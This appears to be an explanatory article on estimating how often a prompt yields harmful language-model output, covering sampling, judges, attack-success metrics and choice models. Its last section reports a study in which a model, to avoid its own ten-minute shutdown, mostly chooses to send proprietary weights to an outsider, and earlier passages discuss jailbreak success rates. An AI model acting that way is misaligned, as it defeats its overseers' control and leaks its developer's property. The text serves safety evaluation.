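# Estimating how often a prompt produces harmful output from sampled model responses

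## What a prompt's rate of harmful output is

A large language model writes text in small pieces, usually picking each one at random with probabilities that it computes from everything before it. The same model can therefore refuse a dangerous request and then comply when given the identical request again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put one request for harmful instructions to a small open model 20 times and got 3 refusals, 9 hedged partial answers and 8 full answers. A prompt's rate of harmful output is the probability that a response to it is harmful, and this describes such a prompt better than the label "safe" or "unsafe". Safety tests usually record only one response per prompt, or a handful, so evaluators rarely see the rate itself. The main question is how much they can learn about the rate from those few responses.

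### How a model assigns probabilities to responses

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures the next step as throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token owns a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the token whose stretch the dart hits comes next. The model adds that token to the text, recomputes all the probabilities and goes again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

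$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Every possible response gets a probability in this way, and together they add up to 1. Any particular long response is very improbable, even the most likely one. A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, so the probability of a refusal has to cover all of them. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, get the probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that amount to it. The harm rate is the same kind of sum, taken over all the harmful responses.

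Temperature is a setting that changes these probabilities before a token is sampled. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and then applies the softmax. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a response opens with "I" (as in "I can't help") with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "Sure" drops to about 0.01, and at $T = 2$ it rises to 0.25. A higher temperature doesn't always mean more harm, however. Larsen found the lowest share of fully compliant responses at temperature 1.0, the highest setting tested, possibly because the text had become less coherent.

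Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling one at random. Software treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding. In the example above, every response would then open with "I", even though "Sure" has a 10% chance of being chosen under sampling.

Greedy decoding gives a nearly fixed response to each prompt. The response can still vary because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. That order can depend on which other requests are in the same batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the tiny difference can swap the top two tokens when their scores almost tie. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case where the greedy response of the open model Qwen3-8B changed from the 58th token on when the same prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone.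 In Larsen's test, five greedy runs gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Outside evaluators can't always choose these settings. For example, a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In such cases, evaluators measure the rate at the provider's settings.

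### Draws, judges and the harm rate

A draw is one response sampled from the model for a prompt. A judge labels that response harmful (1) or not harmful (0), and may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function of both the response and the prompt. Some judges give a graded score, so someone has to pick the cutoff at which a response counts as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counts a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher.

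The harm rate of a prompt $x$, for a model $M$ at settings $s$, is the probability that the judge labels one draw harmful:

$$p(x) = P(\text{judge says harmful} \mid x, M, s) = \sum_{y} P_{M,s}(y \mid x)\, J(x, y)$$

Here $J(x, y)$ is the judge's label, so the sum is the total probability of the responses that the judge would label harmful. Angell and colleagues call this quantity "query-risk". *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines it for responses up to a fixed length, and gives the example of a prompt whose greedy response is a refusal but whose harmful responses have a total probability of 0.28.

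*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prompt asking how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. For illustration, we can assume that this prompt's harm rate is that same 0.28. An evaluator samples ten responses, and the judge returns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Three of the ten are harmful, so the observed fraction is 0.3. Another ten draws might well contain one harmful response or five, and about 4% of the time they would contain none. A single draw would be harmless 72% of the time. The evidence varies from sample to sample while the harm rate stays at 0.28.

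The judge and the settings are part of the definition, so changing either changes the rate. In Larsen's example of 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, the harmful fraction is 0.40 if partial answers count as harmless and 0.85 if they count as harmful. Larsen also spread those 20 responses over four temperatures, so strictly speaking the count mixes four harm rates. Judges also make mistakes, which makes the measured rate differ from the true one.

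### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The harm rate of one prompt is easy to confuse with three other quantities: the average harm rate over a set of prompts, the share of prompts with at least one harmful sampled response, and how harmful the prompt itself is. Published work often uses "attack success rate" for either of the first two.

An evaluator can estimate the average harm rate across prompts with a single draw per prompt, because the errors on individual prompts tend to cancel out. The share of prompts with at least one harmful draw, however, grows with the number of draws. A prompt with harm rate $p$ gives at least one harmful response in $k$ draws with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$. When Angell and colleagues ran 313 harmful requests through Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% produced harmful output with one greedy response each, and 74.0% did so at least once with 10,000 draws each at temperature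 1.0.

A set's rate distribution is how harm rates vary across its prompts. Two sets can have the same average rate but different distributions. Suppose every prompt in one set of 100 has a harm rate of 0.2, while in another set of 100, 20 prompts have a rate of 1 and the other 80 have a rate of 0. Both sets average 0.2. With ten responses sampled per prompt, about 89 prompts in the first set will give at least one harmful response, compared with exactly 20 in the second.

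*SafeTune* (2026) sampled three responses to each of 137 prompts. With the small model Qwen3.5 0.8B, 46.7% of all responses were harmful, and 74.5% of prompts produced at least one harmful response. With Gemma3 1B, the figures were 29.2% and 54.0%. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how harm rates vary across prompts. If every prompt had a harm rate of 0.467 with Qwen3.5, about 85% of them should have produced at least one harmful response in three tries. The actual share was about ten points lower, so the harmful responses must have been concentrated on some of the prompts.

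Confusing the average with the share can invalidate a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one way of getting past a model's safeguards and 31% for another. For the first method, the original researchers sampled 392 responses per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if that response was harmful. For the second, they sampled one response per prompt. A prompt with a harm rate of only 0.01 has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 392 draws, so repeated sampling alone could explain much of the gap.

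Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses per prompt at each of many settings, using 100 prompts and two Llama 2 models. The average harm rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose with temperature. Even while the average stayed flat, many prompts became less likely to produce harm, and others went from a rate of practically zero to a small positive rate.

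The harmfulness of the prompt itself depends only on the request, whatever model receives it. Researchers usually take it from a dataset's labels, which can be questionable. In one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that question counts as a failure, even though it wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of a usage policy.

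### Why the rate belongs to a prompt and a model together

Mishra and colleagues compared prompt labels with what models wrote. They took 6,000 prompts from four public sources and collected one response to each prompt from each of seven open models. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. They dropped 56 unclear cases, which left 41,944 pairs of prompt and response.

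About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so at least 93% of the responses to malicious-labeled prompts were safe. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, hardly better than chance. Part of this mismatch arises because two of the four sources use "malicious" to mean a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions but doesn't necessarily ask for anything dangerous.

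The share of harmful responses differed a good deal between models:

| Model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.19% |

All seven models answered the same prompts, and with about 6,000 responses per model, the gap between harm rates of 1.5% and 6.19% is far too large to be due to chance. So a harm rate can't be a property of the prompt alone. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger model had the lower harm rate in the Qwen and Llama families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest.

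Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful response from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. The 159 prompts may not be safe for the other six models, because each model answered each prompt only once. Mishra and colleagues don't report the decoding settings, but if the responses were random draws, a prompt with a harm rate of 0.2 on all seven models would get exactly one harmful response 37% of the time.

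Better evidence comes from 43 prompts on which all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. There can be at most 332 prompts on which exactly three models failed, and seven models make 35 possible trios. If each prompt had the same rate on every model, each trio should account for fewer than ten prompts. The Gemma trio accounts for 43, so at least some prompts have different rates on different models.

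### Why very small rates matter

The expected number of harmful outputs is the number of requests multiplied by the harm rate. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day at a rate of 0.000001, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. Some days would have two or three, and about 37% of days would have none. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion people each sent one request at that rate, the expected number would be a thousand. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 responses to a prompt with this rate would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful output.

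Real users send many different prompts, so the expected number of harmful outputs is the sum of the harm rates of all their requests. Most of that sum can come from a few prompts with high rates or from a huge number with tiny rates, and the average rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. A developer who wants to know which prompts produce the harm needs the distribution of rates, including its rare high values.

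Predicting or measuring these rates raises several questions. Can a theory of choice predict how often each answer occurs, or only which answer is most common? What can an evaluator infer about a prompt's rate from one response, or from the model's token probabilities? How many sampled responses are needed for a usable estimate, and what can replace counting when the rate is one in a million? How well do the rates of tested prompts predict those of untested prompts?

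## Predicting the share of each answer or only the most common one

People, like language models, often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Psychologists and economists use choice models to predict how often each answer will occur. A choice model gives each option a number, its utility, and turns the utilities into probabilities. A modal rule is simpler and predicts only the most common answer. The two can give very different predictions of harm. If a prompt has a harm rate of 0.3, a modal rule predicts no harm because most responses are harmless.

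### How utilities become shares

Most choice models start from random utility. Each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$ plus a random amount $\varepsilon_i$ that is redrawn for every choice, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total, $u_i + \varepsilon_i$. An option with a low utility is still chosen whenever its random amount is large enough to make up the difference, so it gets a small share of the choices instead of none.

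The exact shares depend on how the noise varies. Suppose each option's noise comes independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that such noise falls below a value $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. If option $i$ draws noise $z$, it wins when every other option $j$ draws less than $z + u_i - u_j$. Multiplying those probabilities together and averaging over all values of $z$ gives

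$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z} \exp\Big(-e^{-z} \sum_j e^{u_j - u_i}\Big)\, dz$$

Substituting $t = e^{-z}$ turns this into the integral of $e^{-tS}$ from zero to infinity, where $S$ is the sum inside the brackets. That integral equals $1/S$, so

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This is the logit form. It applies softmax, the function that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities, to whole answers.

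Several people arrived at these ideas separately. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed noise to explain comparisons between two stimuli. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logit form for paired comparisons in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice, without mentioning noise. The textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* credits the random utility model in economics to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work. In that model, the analyst observes the choice but not the utility.

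With two options, Thurstone's version is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an option's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two versions usually give similar answers. If one option's utility is 1.0 higher than the other's, the logit form gives it a 73% share, and Thurstone's gives it 71% when the noise has the same variance.

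Suppose a model can refuse a request, give safe partial help or comply, and only compliance counts as harmful:

| Answer | Utility $u$ | $e^u$ | Share from the logit form | Forecast from the modal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2.0 | 7.39 | 63% | Always |
| Safe partial help | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23% | Never |
| Comply | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% | Never |

The choice model predicts a harm rate of about 0.14, and the modal rule predicts no harm.

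Adding the same number to all three utilities leaves the shares unchanged, because only the gaps between utilities matter. Multiplying them all by 10 raises the share of refusals to 99.995%. The modal rule gives the same forecast in both cases, since it uses only the order of the utilities. Because scale affects the shares, many choice models include a sensitivity parameter that multiplies the utilities. Raising sensitivity has the same effect as lowering a temperature setting, and as sensitivity grows, the logit form approaches the modal rule.

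The logit form doesn't predict anything about a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. It fits any set of nonzero shares perfectly, because an analyst can take the logarithm of each share and call the result a utility. The logit form makes a testable prediction only when the utilities come from other information, such as features of the request or choices on other prompts.

The way language models are often trained is one reason to expect something like the logit form from them in particular. Developers train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that, with the usual penalty, the best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to its probability under the earlier version multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the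 reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the earlier version complied with a request half the time, and refusing now earns $2\beta$ more reward than complying, the ideal trained model would still comply about 12% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula explains how a model can strongly favor refusing and still have a harm rate well above zero.

### How much harm a modal forecast misses

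Suppose an evaluator samples one response to each of 100 prompts, all with a harm rate of 0.3. A choice model with the right utilities predicts 30 harmful responses, and the actual number will usually fall between 21 and 39. The modal rule, which predicts the most common answer for every prompt, predicts zero. If the harm rate rose to 0.45, the expected number of harmful responses would rise to 45, but the modal rule would still predict zero. The modal rule would predict 100 if the harm rate rose to 0.55.

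These errors would partly cancel out across a set of prompts if about half the prompts had harm rates above 50%. Harm rates in ordinary testing are usually much lower, and averaged under 4% in the test by Mishra and colleagues. Predicting only the most common answer will therefore underestimate harm on almost any realistic set of prompts.

### Why hit rate can't tell the two apart

Researchers often judge a theory of choice by its hit rate, which is the share of observed answers that match the option that is most likely under the theory. Suppose a prompt's harm rate is 0.30. One forecaster predicts 0.30 and another predicts 0.01. Both consider a harmless response more likely, so both have a hit rate of 70%.

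Log loss is a score that depends on the forecast probability itself. For each response, it takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and records the negative of its natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. If the true rate is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the average log loss is

$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1 - p) \ln (1 - q)$$

When the true rate is $p = 0.30$, a forecast of 0.30 has an average log loss of about 0.61, compared with about 1.39 for a forecast of 0.01. The 0.01 forecast loses almost nothing on each harmless response but 4.61 on each harmful one. No forecast has a lower average loss than the true rate. A modal rule, if we read it as a forecast of exactly zero, has an infinite loss after the first harmful response.

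The difference between 1.39 and 0.61 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast distribution is from the true one. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used it in a study of how the small open model Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30. They worded the request in 18 ways, changed the activity of one unit inside the model, and recorded how the probabilities of the 30 answers shifted. They estimated the shift for each wording from the median shift across the other 17.

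These estimates of the probabilities were far more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed, with 89.0% less KL error overall. But both methods correctly predicted the most common answer for 17 of the 18 wordings.

Both methods failed on the same wording. In that case, the change inside the model lowered the probability of 17 from 0.596 to 0.492 and raised the probability of 15 from 0.404 to 0.507, so 15 became the most likely answer. The estimate cut the KL error by 88.9% and was off by only three or four percentage points, but it still put 17 ahead, by roughly 53% to 47%. Huang and Liu chose this prompt for closer study because its answer had switched, so we can't use it to judge how often such misses happen. They are probably rare in this setting, since on every other wording one of the two numbers was at least 20 times as likely as the other.

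For harm rates, getting the most common answer right but its share wrong is more worrying than the reverse. If a prompt has a harm rate of 0.45, a forecast of 0.01 correctly implies that most responses are harmless but underestimates the harm rate by 44 percentage points.

The wrong model can even have a slightly higher hit rate. Looi, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2026), in *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses*, simulated 20,000 choices among three options with asymmetric noise. They fitted a standard model, which assumes symmetric noise, to half of the data. On that half, the standard model had a hit rate of 54.70%, compared with 54.69% for the process that had generated the choices. Its log loss was worse, at 0.9201 compared with 0.9166, and the difference was statistically significant. This small gap is an average per choice, so over 10,000 choices it adds up to strong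 evidence against the standard model.

Even the true process predicted only about 55% of these choices correctly, because the choices were random. Low accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six open models between pairs of lotteries. The best function for each model predicted from 60% to 94% of its held-out choices. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that some models don't follow any of these utility functions, though they point out that a probabilistic model can't be expected to reach 100%. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the utilities are wrong, or that they are right and the model splits its choices about 60 to 40. Repeated responses to the same lottery pairs would settle this, but log loss alone wouldn't.

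### Utilities that predict the favorite

The best-known study of utilities in language models has the same limitation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling. They showed each pair in both orders, and for most experiments they sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the results to estimate an average utility and a variance for each of 500 events.

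This procedure uses the shares of each answer, so it could in principle predict shares. In the main tests, Mazeika and colleagues checked only whether it predicted the more common answer. They reduced each pair's share to a single winner and measured how often the fitted utilities predicted that winner. This measure doesn't distinguish a model that preferred one event 55% of the time from a model that preferred it 99% of the time.

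They also measured how well the utilities predict free-text answers to questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Their "utility maximization score" is the fraction of questions on which the model names the option with its highest utility, and it exceeded 60% for the largest models. A score of 60% on this modal measure could mean either that the model names its top option about 60% of the time on every question, or that it always does so on 60% of the questions and never on the rest. A chooser that followed the logit form exactly, with the utilities from the refusal example, would score 63%.

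*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports higher accuracy of the same type. Its fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices between pairs, averaged over seven models and four subjects. This is good evidence that each model has a fairly stable ranking of the options. To estimate a harm rate, an evaluator also needs the distances between the options' utilities, which matter most for answers that a model rarely gives.

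### What the noise stands for

A logit model can fit the data well without describing how responses vary across repeated draws from one prompt. In economics, the noise usually represents unmeasured factors that affect a choice. With a language model, it can represent sampling randomness, which makes the same prompt produce different responses, or differences between prompts that the utilities leave out. Only sampling randomness gives a single prompt a harm rate strictly between 0 and 1.

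*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily predicting the share of each answer gets mixed up with predicting only the most common one. The researchers asked language models to choose a hotel room for a user. They wrote 480 room descriptions that varied in price, view, floor and other features, and paired them at random into 240 dilemmas. They then fitted a logit model in which a room's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the amount the language model would pay for it. For a harbor view instead of a city view, the main runs gave HK\$511 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK\$116 for GPT-4o and HK\$264 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of human guests found HK\$771.

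Reusens and colleagues ran these dilemmas at temperature 0, so each language model gave a nearly fixed answer to each dilemma. The statistical model fitted to those answers still predicts shares between 0 and 1. They explain that its noise reflects unobserved variation across dilemmas, not randomness in repeated answers to the same one. A predicted share of 70% therefore means that the language model picks the better-scoring room in about 70% of dilemmas with a similar gap in utility.

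If an evaluator fitted a logit model to harmful requests in the same way, a predicted compliance share of 14% could fit very different distributions of harm rates. It could mean that 14% of similar prompts always produce harmful output and the rest never do, or that every similar prompt produces it 14% of the time.

Reusens and colleagues also ran each dilemma ten times at temperature 0.7. The estimated payments were generally close to those at temperature 0, with the largest spread for Llama. This suggests that the average trade-offs don't depend much on sampling. We can't infer from this how often the answer to any particular dilemma changed, which corresponds to a harm rate.

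Some of the unexplained variation comes from wording. The original prompts described the hotel club's benefits, including breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut that description, the value of club access implied by Llama's choices fell from HK\$1,874 to HK\$864. A logit model that records only whether a room includes club access would treat this difference as noise or include it in the estimated value of the club. Harmful requests vary in wording much more than descriptions of hotel rooms do.

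Averaging over the order of the options can also produce a share that no single prompt has. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was listed first and labeled A. They average over the two orders and interpret the resulting 50–50 split as indifference. They have reasonable evidence for this. GPT-4o consistently took the money when they raised it to \$10,000 and the car when they lowered the money to \$1,000, and averaging over orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. But 50% would mislead someone measuring the rate of one prompt, because the model's rate of choosing the money is near 1 when the money is listed first and near 0 when the car is.

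### Two wordings of the same refusal

The logit form has a weakness when two options are nearly the same. It makes the ratio between any two options' shares depend only on their own utilities, so adding another option can't change that ratio. Luce took this property as his axiom, and economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose an analyst lists two wordings of a refusal, "I can't help with that" and "I'm not able to assist," as separate answers and gives each a utility of 2.0. Partial help and compliance keep their utilities of 1.0 and 0.5. Splitting the refusal in two lowers the predicted share of compliance from 14.0% to 8.6% and raises the combined share of refusals from 63% to 77%, even though the model hasn't become any safer.

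The drop occurs because the noise is drawn separately for each refusal, so there are two chances for a refusal to have a high total. With Gumbel noise, this is equivalent to raising the utility of a single refusal by $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

One solution is to let similar options share their noise. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* presents the nested logit model, which places similar options on the same branch of a tree, such as trains and buses under public transport. If both refusals are on one branch and share all their noise, compliance stays at 14%. The probit models that Looi and colleagues study also allow the noise of different options to be correlated.

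For free-text responses, an analyst can avoid the problem by assigning utilities to categories of answer instead of individual wordings. If the analyst lists two equally common wordings of a refusal separately, each should get a utility of 2.0 minus 0.69, which keeps the total share of refusals at 63%.

In a multiple-choice prompt, the options are part of the text, so adding a second refusal option changes the prompt and may change the model's behavior. Language models don't seem to follow Luce's axiom in such cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six conditions from utility theory, and the models as a group satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives least well. A harm rate measured with three options may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with four, even if the harmful option is the same in both.

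Other random utility models drop Luce's axiom but still limit how shares can change. As long as the utilities and noise of the old options stay the same, adding a new option cannot raise any old option's share. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) checked limits of this kind by having two language models choose from 8,807 different menus of Apple Watches. It measured how far each language model's choices were from the nearest pattern that any random utility model could produce. DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices were closer to such a pattern than GPT-6 Luna's.

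### When a model switches between rules

The logit form also assumes that a single set of utilities underlies all the responses. A model might instead switch between several fixed rules and follow each one exactly. Suppose that in 70% of its responses a model refuses any request that names a weapon, and in the other 30% it complies with any request that gives a professional reason. A request with both features then has a harm rate of 0.30.

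The two theories make different predictions if the user adds more professional reasons. Under the mixture of rules, the harm rate stays at 0.30, because the rule that produces the refusals doesn't depend on the reasons given. A logit model that starts at 0.30 and adds 1.0 to the utility of complying for each extra reason predicts 0.54 after one more reason and 0.76 after two. Both theories fit the original prompt perfectly, so an evaluator can't tell from its harm rate alone which one to use for the next prompt.

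There is some evidence that mixtures of rules predict shares well. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) applied such a mixture to thousands of choices that people made between pairs of lotteries. The model has 12 fixed rules, including one based on the most likely outcomes and one based on anticipated regret. Each rule picks the left or right lottery or gives no answer. The predicted share for the left lottery is the total weight of the rules that pick it, divided by the total weight of the rules that give an answer. The weights change with features of the lottery pair, such as how complex the trade-off is.

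Seror's model had a mean squared error of 0.0117 on choice shares, compared with 0.0222 for a neural network version of expected utility theory and 0.0114 for the most accurate benchmark. Its typical error was about 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for the expected utility network. A handful of all-or-nothing rules can therefore produce realistic shares between 0 and 1. The people in this dataset were choosing between gambles online, so the result isn't evidence of which rules a language model uses, or whether it uses any.

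The evidence from language models is less direct. Suppose a model's choices come from one set of utilities with independent, identically distributed noise. If it prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on several models and datasets, including moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for sampling error to explain.

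Switching between rankings could produce violations like these. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C in a third of its responses, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It will prefer A to B two thirds of the time and B to C two thirds of the time, but A to C only one third of the time. A single utility for each option plus independent noise of the same kind cannot reproduce this pattern, but a broader random utility model can, because it lets the noise for one option depend on the noise for another.

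### When the modal rule is good enough

Predicting only the most common answer works well when that answer has nearly all the probability and the goal is to predict a single response. Some prompts produce one answer nearly every time, even when they ask for variety.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sampled 100 separate responses for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2% of responses. Its share of "1" stayed near zero until the requested probability reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, made almost no difference. Seven other models behaved similarly. A modal rule that names the option with the higher requested probability would predict nearly all of these answers correctly, far more than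 a choice model that predicted each answer at its requested probability.

In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room in every dilemma when the prompt described the user as a student traveling on a tight budget. The rule "choose the cheaper room" therefore predicts every answer, but Reusens and colleagues couldn't fit a logit model to these choices, because a larger weight on price would always have fitted better.

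Neither result necessarily holds for other prompts. When Yang and Zhang described a coin-matching game whose best strategy is to choose at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still gave nearly all-or-nothing answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave more mixed ones. A business version of a similar game produced irregular results. Responses to harmful requests can be just as mixed. In Larsen's example, no type of answer made up half of the 20 responses. Predicting only the most common type, partial help, would miss all eight full answers.

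Predicting only the most common answer may not be enough to estimate harm, even when the answer rarely varies. If a prompt has a harm rate of 0.001, this prediction is right 99.9% of the time but misses every harmful response.

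## Choice models applied to harmful actions

A choice model can forecast a harm rate only if its utilities come from something other than the rate itself. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tried to get such utilities by measuring a language model's separate rankings of various goals and various harms. They used the two rankings to predict when the model would do harm to protect a goal. They then presented some of the same conflicts as free-text questions, tool calls and a simulated office mailbox, where forced choices predicted the model's behavior much less accurately.

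### Measuring actions instead of wordings

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 language models on 1,367 short moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They defined the "action likelihood" of an action as the total probability of all the responses that choose it. A harm rate is therefore the action likelihood of the harmful action. To estimate these likelihoods, they sampled five responses to each wording of the clear-cut dilemmas and ten to each wording of the ambiguous ones, and counted how many chose each action.

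Scherrer and colleagues worded each dilemma six ways, using three ways of asking and both orders of the actions. They averaged over all six, which can hide an order effect like GPT-4o's in the choice between money and a car. They therefore also measured how much the answers vary within a wording and between wordings. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) explains this distinction.

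The survey's method of handling refusals wouldn't work for harm rates. Scherrer and colleagues instructed some models not to refuse, left remaining refusals out of the count, and entered 0.5 when a wording produced no valid answer. Suppose a model refuses in six of ten draws, picks the harmful action in three, and picks the harmless one in one. The harmful action's estimated likelihood is 0.75, but the observed harm rate is 0.3. Jaipersaud and Creager avoid this by keeping every response in the count.

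### Conflicts between a goal and a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager tested one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The conflicts pair each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms. The goals range from finishing a weekly status report on time to preventing one hundred deaths. The harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

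The simplest version describes the conflict in a few lines and asks for a single letter, one for doing the harm and one for refusing and losing the goal. The researchers don't need to sample anything here, because they can read the logits of the two letters. The difference between them is the logit margin:

$$d = z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{refuse}}, \qquad p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

This is the logit form of a choice model with two options, so the margin $d$ is the gap between their utilities. A margin of 0 gives the harmful letter a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives it 88%, and a margin of −2 gives it 12%. Each conflict has ten wordings, from five questions with the options in two orders, and the researchers average over them.

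The running example is a conflict in which the assigned goal is to prevent a ten-minute shutdown of the model, and the harm is sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider. The harmful letter has an average probability of 0.84, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.66.

### Predicting the margin from two scales

To predict these margins, Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model two other kinds of question. One asked which of two lost goals would be worse, and the other asked which of two harmful actions would be worse to perform. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers. It gives every goal $i$ a number $u_i$ so that

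$$P(\text{losing } i \text{ is worse than losing } k) \approx \sigma(u_i - u_k)$$

and does the same for harms. The result is one scale of importance for goals and another of severity for harms.

The scales fit the comparisons well, predicting the right direction for 92.7% of held-out goal comparisons and 96.0% of held-out harm comparisons. However, averaging may make the answers look more consistent than they are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on trade-offs between moral values and found that their choices often didn't fit any single ranking. Combining the data had hidden this. Jaipersaud and Creager average over ten wordings before fitting, though removing any one question or reversing the options left their rankings almost unchanged.

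The next step combines the two scales to predict the margin for goal $i$ and harm $j$:

$$d_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

Here $G_i$ and $H_j$ are the standardized scale values. The margin moves toward harm as the goal becomes more important and toward refusal as the harm becomes more severe. The comparisons used to build the scales never paired a goal with a harm, so only three numbers in the formula have to be estimated from the conflicts.

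The researchers measured its accuracy on held-out conflicts with $R^2$, the share of the variation in margins that a prediction accounts for:

| Prediction based on | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
| Both, added together | 0.558 |
| Both, plus an adjustment for each category of harm | 0.590 |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 0.592 |
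| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | 0.810 |

The additive formula did almost as well on held-out goals (0.544) and held-out harms (0.557). It can therefore make predictions for a conflict involving a new goal, as long as the model has compared that goal with others. The method in the last row of the table can't do this, because it has to estimate each goal's effect from the conflicts.

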